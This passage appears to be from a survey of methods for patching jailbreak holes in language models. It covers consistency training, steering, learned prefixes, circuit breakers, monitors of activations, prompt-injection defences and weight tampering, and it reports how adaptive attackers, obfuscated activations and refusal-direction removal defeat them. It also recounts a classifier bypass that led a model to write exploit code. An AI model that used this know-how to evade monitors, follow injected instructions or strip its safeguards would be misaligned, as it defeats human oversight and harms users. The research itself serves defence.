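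Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted both versions to five models that reason before they answer. In one of their pairs, the plain request asks for instructions for making explosives. In the wrapped version, a chemistry professor asks about the materials and processes for a risk assessment. ACT reduces

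L = the sum of |h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)|² over all layers and shared tokens

Here h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. The two requests end in different words, so the shared tokens are only the six or so markers after the user's text. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at these markers. In these models, the last of the markers start the reasoning.

Suppose the plain request gives an activation of (5, 3) at one of these markers and the wrapped request gives (2, 1). The squared distance is 3² + 2², or 13, and training reduces it by moving the wrapped request's activation toward (5, 3), where the model refuses. Another jailbreak of the same request might start at (4, 0). Adding the fixed vector (3, 2) would correct only the first jailbreak and move the other to (7, 2). ACT trains the model to bring both to (5, 3).

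The loss also penalizes any change from the original activations on harmless prompts. ACT therefore has a definite target for both kinds of prompt, and a model trained with it should give its usual refusal to harmful ones. Circuit breakers only push harmful activations away from their original values, which can produce incoherent text.

Each model trained on about 100 pairs of plain and wrapped requests, plus 100 harmless prompts. Shah and colleagues generated the wrapped requests with PAIR or took them from existing collections of PAIR attacks. BCT used the same prompts but also needed the original model's full answer to each plain prompt, including its chain of thought. BCT therefore trains on hundreds or thousands of tokens per example, compared with about six for ACT.

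### An attacker that learns

The static test used 98 harmful requests that were not in the training data, each inside one prewritten jailbreak. For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker against every version of every model.

The attacker was a language model with seven billion weights. It wrote a jailbreak, received the target model's answer and a score for how harmful that answer was, and revised the jailbreak, for up to five rounds. Reinforcement learning on 15 harmful requests, with about 1,800 attempts in all, made it better at finding jailbreaks that worked on the target. It then had 40 attempts at each of 100 requests, including the original 15. The attack on a request counted as successful if any of its 40 attempts produced a harmful answer.

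Each cell gives the result for the original model, then after output training (BCT), then after activation training (ACT).

| Model | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% / 18.4% / 0.0% | 100% / 30% / 0% | 80.3% / 79.3% / 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% / 51.0% / 2.4% | 100% / 36% / 14% | 60.9% / 58.8% / 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% / 14.3% / 11.2% | 88% / 57% / 33% | 69.6% / 69.2% / 66.9% |
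| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% / 0.0% / 1.0% | 97% / 15% / 0% | 75.9% / 73.5% / 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% / 0.0% / 4.5% | 94% / 1% / 1% | 83.1% / 80.7% / 75.2% |

ACT did at least as well as BCT against the adaptive attacker in every model, and often much better. Static tests alone would have missed some of this difference. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT scored perfectly against the prewritten jailbreaks but failed on 15% of requests against the adaptive attacker. Even with ACT, the attacker still got harmful answers from Gemma-4-E4B-it to a third of the requests.

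No successes in 100 requests is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so the zeros are impressive but don't mean that nothing can get through. The attacker was also far from the strongest possible one. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, its 40 attempts succeeded on 36% of requests, while a single prewritten jailbreak had succeeded on 51%. Its starting examples were PAIR-style jailbreaks, the same kind that the models had trained on, so it may not have explored very different ones such as ciphers. Shah and colleagues didn't test attacks like GCG, which use the model's gradients.

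ACT fared worse against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions to the model that the user never intended. Shah and colleagues trained separate versions of the models to ignore such instructions. On one set of prewritten injections, ACT reduced the success rate for Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.9% to 2.0%, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts per task still succeeded 96.3% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the adaptive attacker's success rate was 59.3% with ACT and 94.4% with BCT.

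### When the reasoning has already gone wrong

Shah and colleagues also took reasoning that had led an undefended model to comply with jailbreaks and inserted it into the trained models as if it were their own. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, while most models trained with BCT followed the inserted reasoning. Qwen3-8B with ACT refused all 82 test prompts even when the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a harmful answer.

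This is somewhat surprising, because ACT changes activations only before the reasoning starts, and the content of the reasoning can affect whether a model refuses. A likely explanation is that later tokens keep attending to the markers' activations, so the early signal is still available when the answer begins. BCT trains the model on safe reasoning followed by a safe answer, so the model gets little practice at refusing after unsafe reasoning.

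### Which version is better?

Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for jailbreaks. On Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded an average of 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, the model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. Using both methods gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

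Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini's reasoning, so BCT had no long chains of thought to copy. They also used between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model, and 100 may be too few for BCT to learn a general lesson from text. Their attacks were mostly static, and static attacks also favor BCT in some of Shah and colleagues' models. The evidence for ACT's advantage is strongest for reasoning models facing an attacker who can adapt.

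### What the training damages

ACT's better protection comes with a larger loss of ability. It lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. The largest loss was in GPT-OSS-20B, where BCT gave the same protection against the adaptive attacker with less than a third of the loss. Shah and colleagues marked a question wrong if the reasoning didn't finish in time, so part of the drop may come from models that reasoned for too long, which would still be a problem for users.

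False refusals are harder to judge because Shah and colleagues didn't report how often their trained models refuse harmless requests, and PatchBench showed that an exam score can be a very poor measure of such refusals. The results for Gemini suggest that ACT causes fewer of them, but those results come from another model and only 191 harmless prompts. Before using ACT, a developer would need to test it on harmless requests similar to the ones it blocks.

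Consistency training can also change behavior unrelated to jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* (2026) tests seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of its work, but made sycophancy worse. BCT and ACT both reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' tests, but the training pairs in those tests targeted it directly. A developer who trains only on jailbreaks should probably check for sycophancy afterward.

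A more basic limit is that consistency training copies whatever the model does with the plain request, so it can't repair a model that answers the plain request too. Irpan and colleagues removed such cases from their data to avoid making the model consistently unsafe.

### A patch in front of the prompt

The smallest trained patch is the learned prefix from Arif and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B, its fifty tokens have 4,096 numbers each, for a total of about 205,000 trainable numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The file is 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model, so a company could easily send it to customers who run the model on their own computers.

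Training needs answers from a safer model, though any model that produces suitable answers will do. The prefix first learns to reproduce the safer model's answers. It then trains on pairs of answers, learning to make the safer model's refusal more likely than the harmful answer from the model being patched.

Arif and colleagues tried this on versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama that they had made vulnerable by fine-tuning them to follow instructions. These models gave unsafe answers to 68% to 70% of 320 plain harmful requests without the prefix, and to none with it. The prefix also stopped every jailbreak in a second test, while an ordinary written safety instruction stopped none.

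The evidence for that perfect jailbreak score is weak. The test used 100 sampled requests and three kinds of attack: PAIR with only five attempts per request, a simplified version of GCG, and ready-made templates. Shah and colleagues' attacker had 40 attempts per request, after training on the model it attacked. All three kinds of attack also succeeded 100% of the time on the unpatched models, so the test shows that a prefix can restore refusals to a model that had almost none. It provides little evidence about whether a prefix can close a remaining hole in a model that already resists most attacks.

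A model that refused everything would have scored just as well, and Arif and colleagues didn't test these patches on harmless requests. They did check fluency, by measuring how predictable the text was. For all three models, the patched version and the safer model scored the same to four decimal places, which suggests that they were giving nearly the same stock refusals. With a different prefix, trained to reduce toxic language, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points, but Aya-23-8B's fell by 5.4.

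### What training adds to a vector

Training with ACT is fairly close to steering in some models. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original activations at the shared markers to get one direction for each layer. When they added these directions to the original Qwen3-8B at a strength of 10, it refused every jailbreak in the static test. Subtracting them from the trained model reduced its refusal rate to 1.2%, so someone with the weights could reverse most of the training this way.

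The recovered vector was less convenient to use than the trained model. At a strength of 5, it caused no false refusals in Qwen3-8B but stopped only 61.2% of the jailbreaks. At 10, the model also refused 20.7% of harmless prompts. At its best setting, Qwen3-1.7B refused 99.0% of jailbreaks but also 56.1% of harmless prompts. The vector made Gemma-4-E4B-it refuse only 33.7% of the jailbreaks, while the trained model resisted 88.8%. Either training Gemma did something that a single vector per layer doesn't capture, or the researchers didn't find the right layers and strength.

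Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with a method that only reads activations. They trained a small classifier to check the activations at every token of the answer and replace the answer with a refusal if it detected harm. They set the threshold so that it refused about as many harmless requests as the model with circuit breakers. Across five tests on Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the classifier and to 3.1% with circuit breakers. Circuit-breaker training did better, but the classifier provided most of the benefit without changing the model. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, however, and an adaptive attack might have widened the gap.

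No study has yet directly compared ACT with AdaSteer or AlphaSteer on the same models and attacks. The evidence for ACT is stronger mainly because Shah and colleagues attacked it harder. Steering has had few adaptive tests, and in a direct comparison it might do better than those tests suggest, or much worse.

### Is it still a patch?

By cost, all of these methods qualify.

| Method | Training material | Training needed |
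|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Harmful answers and ordinary text | 20 minutes on one graphics processor |
| Latent adversarial training | Harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal | Under 12 hours on one graphics processor |
| ACT | About 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts | Up to 70 passes over the prompts |
| BCT | The same, plus a full answer to every plain prompt | Usually 4 to 6 passes over the answers |
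| Learned prefix | 1,079 examples | 1.7 hours on one graphics processor |

These figures are for models with at most 20 billion weights, and a leading model would need far more computation for each pass. The test on Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that consistency training can run on a commercial model. But preparing the data and retesting the model may take more resources than the training itself. ACT needs about 100 jailbreaks that work, each with its plain version, and Shah and colleagues found it hard to collect that kind of jailbreak in large numbers. A user's report supplies one, so the developer has to generate the others. Training also changes how the model processes every text, so the developer should repeat the full set of safety and ability tests before release.

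It is less clear that the methods target a single hole. Shah and colleagues trained on many kinds of harmful request, and Zou and colleagues covered several categories of harm, so both made the model more resistant in general. Most developers benefit from this because it stops more variants. A developer who wants a narrower change can restrict the training data, but then has less reason to expect protection elsewhere.

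Repeated patches are the bigger problem. Arif and colleagues trained prefixes for Llama-2-7B against toxic language, gender bias and harmful answers, in that order. Before patching, every prompt in their toxicity test led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The first patch reduced that to 43% of prompts. After they trained the same prefix on the other two faults, the figure rose back to 85%. Freezing each prefix and placing the next one beside it gave 93%. Averaging three separately trained prefixes gave 99%, and the model then handled harmful requests slightly worse than it had with no patch.

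Mixing old examples into the new training didn't solve this. In a test with only two faults, the toxicity figure rose to 58% whether or not the new training included half of the earlier examples. A developer might do better to keep the examples from every reported hole and train one new patch on all of them whenever another hole is reported. Each run would take longer than the last, but at a few hours per run this could remain practical for a long while.

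## How easily is a patch bypassed or undone?

Training a new patch on every reported hole prepares a model for known attacks, but an attacker stopped by the patch will look for an attack that nobody has reported. Someone who has the model's weights can also remove the patch.

### Attackers who adapt

Suppose a developer trains a patch on half of a public collection of jailbreaks, which hide harmful requests in Morse code, Swahili and rhyming verse. If the patch stops every jailbreak in the other half, the attack success rate in this static test is zero. But an attacker who finds all three disguises blocked can try a fourth, which the test didn't cover. Such collections also go out of date, because they consist of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models.

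Some researchers test defenses with optimized attacks such as GCG instead of a fixed list of prompts. This doesn't help much unless they adapt the attack to the defense. For example, the unlearning method RMU resisted standard GCG but failed against a modified version.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defense they target. The attacks came from programs that follow the model's gradients or evolve prompts by trial and error, from language models that learn from their own successes, and from people. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense repeats the user's request after any text the model has retrieved, to keep the model on task. Static attacks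 succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defense optimizes a protective prompt, somewhat like Arif and colleagues' learned prefix, and an adaptive attack succeeded against it 98% of the time.

People were the most reliable attackers. More than 500 competed online, and together they broke every defense they faced. On a subset of the tasks, the group succeeded 100% of the time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the people, because a success by any one of them counted for the whole group.

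Adaptive tests also vary in strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page). On Qwen3-4B, the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Against three defenses that did well in the static tests, MetaSecAlign, MELON and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached success rates of 96%, 95% and 71% against the same three. The models and tasks differ, but the result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the defense.

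Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail at all, not how much effort an attack would take. That effort still matters when a company can notice thousands of attempts and close the attacker's account. Nasr and colleagues also didn't test EVA or the consistency training of Shah and colleagues, both of which did fairly well against adaptive attacks run by their own developers.

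### Circuit breakers, tested again

Circuit breakers train a model to break off harmful answers. Zou and colleagues included a demanding test of the method, in which the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens. The attacker needs the model's weights but doesn't have to use real words. The reported success rates were low, which was surprising because attackers with this much freedom nearly always succeed in other areas of machine learning. Schwinn and Geisler therefore repeated the test with a few simple improvements to the attack.

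| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved attack | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved attack, several answers per request | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, an attack counts as successful if any of the answers is harmful. This is fair because an attacker who wants bomb-making instructions needs only one usable answer.

The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than other safety training. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack unrealistic against closed models, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. A company with a closed model could therefore reasonably have discounted the result in 2024, but this became harder to justify a year later, when Nasr and colleagues also reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers using ordinary text.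 Circuit breakers may still stop well-known jailbreaks copied from the internet, as they did in most of the original static tests.

### Evading a monitor

CAST and several other steering methods check the activations to decide when to steer. If an attacker can make a harmful request produce harmless-looking activations, the steering never starts.

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) showed that an attack can bypass monitors of a model's activations. They attacked several kinds of monitor, including probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognize harmful activations. The probes caught 100% of the harmful cases without the attack, but the attack could reduce this to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time.

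They also found two reasons not to give up on monitors. Some types of probe were harder to evade than others, and evasion could make the model less capable. The model wrote worse SQL (a language for querying databases) when it also had to avoid detection. An attacker who wants help with something difficult may therefore get a worse answer, though one who wants a simple fact might lose nothing.

### How JBShield failed, and what replaced it

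JBShield, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks the activations at the end of a prompt for two signals. The toxic signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the jailbreak signal separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both signals are above their thresholds. It then strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal, so that the model treats the request as harmful and refuses.

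JBShield's developers reported that GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded, even when they modified GCG to target its two signals. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) got very different results with a stronger adaptive attack.

JBShield's weakness was that it flagged a prompt only when both signals were high. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5. JBShield flags a jailbreak that scores 0.8 for toxicity and 0.9 for jailbreaking. If the attacker finds a version that scores 0.3 and 0.95, JBShield lets it through, although the jailbreak signal is stronger. Nearly all the successful attacks followed this pattern. In the strongest of the main tests, every attack prompt had a toxic signal below its threshold and a jailbreak signal above its threshold.

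Derya and Sunar report an attack success rate of 53.4% in that test. This is a share of the 88 requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt, so it succeeded on 47 of the original 100. With JBShield's steering included, it succeeded on 27. This drop is a little surprising, since JBShield is supposed to steer only prompts that it flags. After JBShield was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, the attack on the detector still succeeded on 38 to 59 of the 100 requests.

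Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called representation trajectory verification (RTV). It takes the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. In their measurements, the similarities for harmless requests were on one side of zero and those for plain harmful requests were on the other. For the jailbreaks that had defeated JBShield, the similarities were close to zero at layer 18 but had moved toward the harmful side by layer 32. The attack had controlled the activations at one layer but not how later layers transformed them.

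RTV therefore looks for prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. It computes the distance

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

once for each of the two groups. Here μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how its members vary around that average. The distance is therefore measured in units of the group's usual spread. RTV flags the prompt if even the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold.

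Suppose the list had only two numbers, each with a usual spread of 0.1. Harmless requests average (0.3, 0.3) and harmful ones average (−0.5, −0.6). A jailbreak at (0, −0.3) is 3 and 6 spreads from the harmless average, so its distance is √(3² + 6²), or 6.7. Its distance from the harmful average is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8. Both distances exceed a threshold of 3, so RTV flags it. A harmless request at (0.4, 0.2) is only 1.4 from the harmless average and passes. A plain harmful request also passes, and RTV leaves it for the model to refuse.

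The table shows the share of attack prompts that each detector caught. Derya and Sunar used 164 prompts for the first row and 50 for each of the others.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Attack adapted to JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Requests in a text encoding (Base64) | 97% | 100% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

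RTV is worse than JBShield at catching several ordinary attacks. RTV's task is harder, because JBShield needs 30 examples of each type of attack and has to be told the type of each attack, while RTV needs no example jailbreaks. But RTV still misses 42% of PAIR's prompts, which is a serious weakness for a developer using it.

RTV's perfect score in the first row also depends on a threshold that flags about 5% of ordinary prompts. On a service with a million requests a day, that could mean 50,000 false alarms. At a threshold that flags 1% of them, RTV caught 81.1% of the attacks adapted to JBShield.

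Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. It could usually suppress the refusal, but it rarely escaped detection at the same time. Derya and Sunar argue that the two goals conflict because suppressing refusal moves the activations away from the pattern that harmless requests produce.

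This result is much better than JBShield's, but the defense's own designers obtained it, and on only one model. Most of the failed attempts used nearly all the computation they were allowed, so a higher limit might have let more succeed. Bailey and colleagues have also evaded detectors that measure the same kind of distance on raw activations. Derya and Sunar didn't test RTV against attackers who can directly adjust the numbers representing the input.

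### Steering against hidden instructions

A defense without a detector avoids the problem of evasion. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses always-on steering to defend against prompt injection in agents, models that use tools such as an email program or a web browser.

Always-on steering toward refusal does a lot of damage because harmful and harmless requests both arrive in the user's prompt. Steering against prompt injection can be more selective because the software tracks which tokens came from the user and which came from a tool. A model should rarely follow instructions it finds in an email or on a web page, so the developer can apply steering to all of that text and not to the user's request.

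To find the steering direction, Russinovich compared the model's activations when it followed an injected instruction with those when it resisted one. A direction qualified only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injected instructions and adding it made the model follow more. Some directions separated attacks from harmless text very well but failed this causal test, so a good detector doesn't necessarily provide a good steering vector.

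While the model reads the output of a tool, CounterSteer changes each activation h at a few layers:

h ← |h| · (h − s·d) / |h − s·d|

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and s is the strength. The formula subtracts s·d from h and then restores h's original length. If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and s is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling to length 5 gives (0, 5).

The table shows results on AgentDojo, a static test in which agents do tasks such as banking and handling email. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the model completed with steering, as a percentage of the number it completed without steering.

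| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

All the attacks that still worked on GPT-OSS-20B involved tasks where the user had told the model to follow instructions in the retrieved text. Steering can't determine whether the model should obey those instructions. Steering also reduced performance more on some other tasks. On a harder set of agent tasks, GLM-4.5-Air completed 78.8% as many as it had without steering.

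The adaptive tests were fairly thorough. One attacker repeatedly rewrote each injection after seeing how the defended agent responded. CounterSteer reduced its success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. In another test, Russinovich gave the attacker the exact steering vector, and the attacker still succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal. In tool hijacking, the injected text makes the agent take an action the user never asked for, such as forwarding private emails. In parameter manipulation, the injected text changes a detail of the action the user requested, for example so that a bill payment goes to the attacker's account.

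Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each attack on 18 tasks with GPT-OSS-20B. With CounterSteer, tool hijacking succeeded with at least one wording in 3 of the 18 tasks, and parameter manipulation did in 13. Steering reduced the success rate of parameter manipulation from 70.8% to 30.3% per attempt, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. This weakness was hard to predict from the static single-request tests, where no kind of attack succeeded more than 13.5% of the time against the same defended model.

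The planted line may not look like an instruction. It can be a false entry on a bill that the agent needs to read to do its job. Russinovich could detect the decision to use a false detail in the model's activations only when the model was writing that detail into the tool call, not while it was reading the document. Steering at that later point didn't solve the problem. SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, reduced parameter manipulation to 1 of 18 tasks, though its training had included the same styles of wording. Russinovich suggests tracking where each detail in a tool call came from, which requires changing the software around the model.

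### When the attacker has the weights

Most of these attacks leave the defense in place, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without JBShield, RTV or CounterSteer, since all three are extra code. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the model's own refusals also takes little effort or compute.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how widespread the problem is by tampering with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless data and disturbing the activations. For each combination of model and method, they searched for the settings that most damaged the model's safety. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a specific and convincing answer.

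They counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on the MMLU-Pro exam. Without this rule, a model too damaged to give useful answers could look dangerous. For example, fine-tuning could make Qwen3-8B comply with nearly anything, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so any bomb-making instructions it gave probably wouldn't work.

Even with the rule, at least one kind of tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 in every model. Most of the 21 models have 8 billion weights or fewer, but more limited tests of larger models showed no sign that size makes tampering less effective. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

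The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B with added protection, among them one with circuit breakers and one trained with disturbed activations. The developers of these two methods designed them mainly to stop harmful inputs, and in their tests both greatly reduced jailbreaks. But neither made the model much harder to tamper with, so a good score against jailbreaks doesn't indicate how long a patch will last in an open-weight model.

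### Undoing a patch by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness scores in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Llama-3-8B's score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Hossain and colleagues looked for the most damaging settings, so an ordinary user's fine-tuning would probably raise the score less. Adding another patch can also make a model less safe. Xiong and colleagues found that steering a model to write JSON made it easier to jailbreak.

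These tests don't cover computed edits such as DELMAN's or ROSI's. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter the weights that an edit changed, and if the user's data contains no harmful requests, the training won't penalize the model for losing its refusals.

Merging is another risk. People often combine the skills of several fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights. If one version has an edit ΔW and the other doesn't, an equal average contains only half of it:

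½(W + ΔW) + ½W = W + ½ΔW

Half an edit may have no visible effect. Suppose again that a model refuses any request whose projection onto the refusal direction is above 3, and that an edit raises a jailbreak's projection from 1 to 4. If the effect is proportional to the edit, half the edit raises the projection to only 2.5, and the merged model still answers the request.

Compression can also distort an edit. Users often shrink a model by rounding its weights to a limited set of values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, an edit that changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.34 disappears, because both numbers round to 0.3. An edit from 0.34 to 0.36 becomes a change from 0.3 to 0.4, five times as large as intended. Across millions of weights, many of these errors cancel out, so the arithmetic alone can't predict whether a particular edit survives. A developer who expects users to merge or compress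 a model should repeat the safety tests on merged and compressed copies.

### Spreading refusal over more directions

A developer can try to make refusal harder to remove. Removing a single direction works so well because refusal is concentrated along it. Labunets traced this concentration partly to training examples in which nearly every refusal begins the same way.

The stable rank, R, measures how concentrated a set of activations is. It is their total squared size divided by the part that lies along the strongest direction. Removing that direction leaves 1 − 1/R of the total, which is 20% when R is 1.25 and 60% when R is 2.5. In the small OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, R was about 1 to 3 for ordinary sets of 60 harmful prompts, although it could have been as high as 60.

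To test whether training causes the concentration, Labunets applied one small training step toward a refusal and measured how the activations changed. On average, they moved along nearly the same line as the refusal direction. Training toward an answer that wasn't a refusal moved them the opposite way.

In the most direct test, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with sets of refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set until it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the strongest single direction (estimated by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues had done). All the copies refused at similar rates before the removal, so the difference probably comes from the variety.

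Varying the refusals in a developer's training data would take little work, but the method needs testing on larger models. Training on varied refusals also doesn't guarantee that the model will vary its own. In another of Labunets's tests, the model's refusals began in far fewer ways than those in the dataset. Most importantly, the attacker in these tests removed only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues had already removed several at once in another small model, and an attacker could do the same here. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defense by themselves.

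### Training a model to resist tampering

A more ambitious approach includes the attack in the training. In TAR, the best-known version, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still be safe after that fine-tuning. The developer hopes that further training then can't easily restore harmful answers.

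Papers on such methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to a 2025 review that Hossain and colleagues cite, models withstood several hundred steps at most when other researchers tested them.

Hossain and colleagues' own tests were also discouraging. After tampering, the worst harmfulness score of the protected Llama-3-8B released by TAR's developers was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before tampering, the protected model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

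They then applied seven methods themselves, including TAR, to three models. Two of the methods reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question, yet the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Four other methods changed the average harmfulness score by no more than 0.04 in the two post-trained models.

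The methods did better against a weaker attack, a brief fine-tuning run in which only a small share of the data was harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the methods, Booster and a version of TAR, specifically to resist this attack. The table shows the clearest improvements.

| Method and model | Weak attack, no protection | Weak attack, with protection | Strong attack, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
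| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B (base model) | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B (chat model) | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* appear to have withstood more fine-tuning than earlier tests of this kind had used, but filtering requires training the model from scratch. Among methods that need less compute, Booster's result on Qwen3-8B is the most promising for a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, such a company can limit the length of each run and screen the data, which keeps most attackers closer to the weak attack than the strong one.

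## What do companies do when a deployed model has a hole?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can also change the model's defenses for every user at once after release. The best-documented example is Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the company announced a new safety classifier but no change to the model.

### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on June 9. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only a small group of vetted organizations could use it. Fable 5 was open to the public, so Anthropic added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls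 this a fallback.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

The US government learned of Amazon's report, and on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

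The two sides disagreed about how much the technique exposed. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials believed that it gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, and one official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response. A source close to Anthropic replied that in their first call, the officials gave no details and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

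Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and minor, and it tested other models to support this. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim fairly easy to check. The officials quoted by Fox Business cited no comparable test, so the public evidence favors Anthropic's view of the severity.

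The Commerce Department let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which reduces the number of people who could exploit a hole.

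To repair the hole, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement doesn't give a number for the extra false alarms or a success rate for variants of the technique, so the 99% figure applies only to one fixed, known attack. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

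### How a safety classifier works

Anthropic's classifiers start from a constitution, a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original method. A language model uses the rules to generate many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and the developer trains a smaller model to tell them apart. The first version used one classifier to check requests and another to check each answer while the guarded model was still writing it.

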